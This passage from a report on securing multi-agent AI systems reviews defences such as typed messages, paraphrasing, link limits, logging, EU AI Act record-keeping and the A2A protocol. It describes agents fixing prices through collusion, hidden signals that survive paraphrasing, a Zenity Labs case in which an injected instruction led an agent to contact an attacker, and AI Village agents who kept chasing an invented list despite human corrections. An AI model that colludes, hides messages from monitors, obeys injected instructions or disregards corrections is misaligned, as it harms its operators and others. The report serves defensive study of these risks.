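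Jacob and colleagues used typed messages for a different purpose, to keep injected instructions out. Reid and colleagues cite a study that traced about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents, but that figure doesn't measure how many failures a schema would prevent. They also don't estimate how much typed formats reduce performance, though Jacob and colleagues' agent repaired a third fewer bugs.

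Schemas are less reliable between organisations, because each may interpret a field differently. The supplier's agent might report a refund as "authorised" to mean that someone has approved the request, while the planner takes it to mean that the money is on its way. The framework therefore recommends that the parties define such words in their agreement and that both agents confirm the terms of a deal before they commit to it. A cooling-off period would give people time to cancel. These proposals are based on expert judgement and resemble ordinary commercial contracts.

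The framework recommends paraphrasing as a defense against hidden codes and against injected instructions that spread from agent to agent. For hidden codes, it cites Roger and Greenblatt's experiments and concludes that rewriting blocks many signals but not all. This is a fair reading of the 2023 results, but it omits the later finding that signals in the choice of facts survive paraphrasing almost intact. The framework cites no test for its advice on injected instructions, which is weaker because a faithful rewrite preserves a plainly worded order. In the framework's own example, much of the protection comes from giving the agent that rewrites untrusted text no permission to act.

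### Advice on links and records

To restrict links, Reid and colleagues recommend listing the services each agent may contact and blocking everything else. An agent should treat an address supplied by an outsider as information, not as an instruction to connect. They cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which an injected instruction led an agent to open a new chat connection to an attacker, which shows that agents can add links while they run. The remedy comes from ordinary network security. The framework gives much less guidance on which links inside a team an operator should cut.

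Shared files can also spread errors between agents. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had invented. Another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed, even after people repeatedly told them it didn't. The agents ran on models from different companies, so using a mix of models did not prevent the error. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. This is a sensible inference from one case, but nobody tested whether labels would have helped.

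The framework recommends logging every action and message, along with how each agent interpreted what it received. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. This extends the access management that companies already use for staff and software. Even a complete log may not identify a culprit, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. An investigator can then attribute the harm only to the group.

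The framework also recommends a maximum workload for human reviewers. If the queue exceeds this limit, the operator should slow or pause some agents, or add reviewers. Operators should also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The underlying research measured how people lose concentration when they supervise automated systems, but applying it to teams of agents is an analogy.

### Who operates a control when nobody owns the network

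The table shows who would operate the main controls in each tier.

| Control | One organisation | Several under common rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | The organisation | The shared platform enforces them; the agreement defines the terms | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Limits on links | The organisation | Each organisation, plus a platform that restricts traffic to monitored channels | Each organisation, for its own agents |
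| Logs | The organisation | Each organisation signs its part of a shared log | Each organisation; sharing is voluntary |
| Emergency stop | The organisation | The platform | Nobody for the whole network |

Operators can't always rely on participants to monitor themselves. Sellers profit if their agents fix prices, so they have little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a marketplace's rules require monitoring of each seller's agents and that the marketplace watch for suspicious patterns across all sellers. In their example, which borrows the idea of automatic stops from stock exchanges, the marketplace suspends agents whose price increases match. However, suspending agents for every match would also punish honest competitors.

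The shared log has a similar weakness. A signature shows that the supplier vouches for its record, but doesn't prove that the recorded event happened. The company could compare the supplier's record of the messages between them with its own, but it couldn't check what the supplier's agent did elsewhere in this way. The framework adapts this proposal from a standard for logging within one organisation, so applying it across organisations relies on judgement.

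Open networks have no agreed way to tell agents apart. Security researchers found that the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. This makes any system that counts agents' votes or recommendations easy to manipulate. Technical standards for verifiable identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free security certificates. There is also no clear legal protection for anyone who halts a network that other companies depend on. Until that changes, Reid and colleagues mainly advise treating every outside agent as potentially hostile and limiting what one's own agents can do, an approach that network engineers call zero trust.

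### Two academic reviews

Yang and colleagues cover 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and divide the defences into four types, with representative works for each listed in their summary. The established works had passed peer review or had at least ten citations.

| Type of defence | Established works | Newer works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, permissions and delegation | 6 | 5 |
| Links, trust and group decisions | 11 | 7 |
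| Detection, tracing and containment | 12 | 10 |
| Stored data and information flow | 6 | 8 |

Segmentation and auditing, which correspond to the two middle rows, have the most research behind them. Typed formats and paraphrasing have no category of their own. Yang and colleagues list covert channels among the things that information-flow controls still do not govern well, and found little controlled evidence on leaks through timing or network activity.

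These counts show where researchers have worked, not which defence performs best. Of the 44 works in the review that mainly evaluate security, only 16 tested a defence as well as an attack or failure. Twenty recorded complete runs, but only one of these explicitly mapped the dependencies between events. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a suspected cause by replaying a run with one event changed.

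The largest gap concerns agents like the supplier's. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents was fixed, and in the other two, agents could start new agents only under a single administrator. Researchers have also studied recovery less than prevention. Recovery includes repairing shared files and withdrawing permissions that a malicious agent passed on.

The other review examines written guidance instead of experiments. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. They submitted the work to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had asked for information on the subject. The agentic security guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent. The two lowest average scores across the frameworks were 1.23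 for the unpredictability of agents and 1.34 for data leaks, both below the minimum of 2 that Nguyen and colleagues expected. Five threats received no coverage.

The 65.3 percent probably overstates OWASP's coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers most of any single category, which would be impossible if OWASP covered 65.3 percent of all threats in the same sense. If the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3, OWASP averaged 1.96, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33 percent.

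The list of threats also depends on judgement. A generative model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and a specialist in agent systems reviewed them before the researchers organised the final list. The scores measure whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its advice works, so the review can't establish which of the four measures is best supported. The review also identifies a problem with asking people to approve agents' actions. A job that would need one approval may need five when five agents share it, and tired reviewers start to approve everything.

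### Record-keeping duties in the EU

The European Union will soon require some logging by law. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*.

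This duty doesn't apply yet because an amending law postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The refund project probably isn't high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to it at all.

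Article 12 doesn't mention messages between agents, but it doesn't restrict logs to a system's inputs and outputs either. A message that led a hiring system to reject applicants unfairly could count as an event relevant to identifying a risk. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* interprets the duty as logging each model run. An operator who logs every agent separately this way will capture most messages, because one agent's output becomes another's input. But if the operator treats the whole team as one system and logs only what enters and leaves it, the messages will be missing. The article doesn't make clear which approach is enough.

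The more specific requirements also do not mention agents. They cover systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. According to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must record the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the person who verified the result. Article 12 as a whole is based on a legal judgement that operators should be able to trace what a system did, not on tests of agents.

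### What Agent2Agent requires

The company and its supplier could also look for guidance in the protocol they use. Agent2Agent reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *A2A Protocol*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, following an internet convention.

An early version of Google's specification already required servers to authenticate every request. The requesting agent has to obtain its credentials, such as a secret key, outside the protocol. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* describes a new way to check a digital signature on an agent card. As API7's *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains, a valid signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is safe. Each operator has to decide which signers to trust and what to do when a key is withdrawn. These checks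 are long established in web security, but they can't stop a properly identified supplier's agent from passing on an injected instruction.

Only the web request that carries a message identifies the sender, so a company that stores just the messages may be unable to tell later who sent them.

Tyk's *A2A protocol* describes the protocol's formal schema for messages, tasks and their results. A program can use this schema to reject messages with the wrong structure, but valid messages may contain free text, so the company would have to write and enforce its own schema for the content. The structure can also cause confusion between versions because, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a request that doesn't state its version counts as version 0.3.

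*A2A Protocol* describes the specification as intentionally minimal and lists audit trails among the features that vendors add. One such product, Oktsec, blocks any link the operator hasn't approved, limits how fast each agent can send messages and keeps a log that reveals tampering. Two companies can therefore follow the same protocol and keep very different records. Before the planner sends its first question about refunds, the company and the supplier would need to agree on what each will log, how long they will keep it and who may read it.
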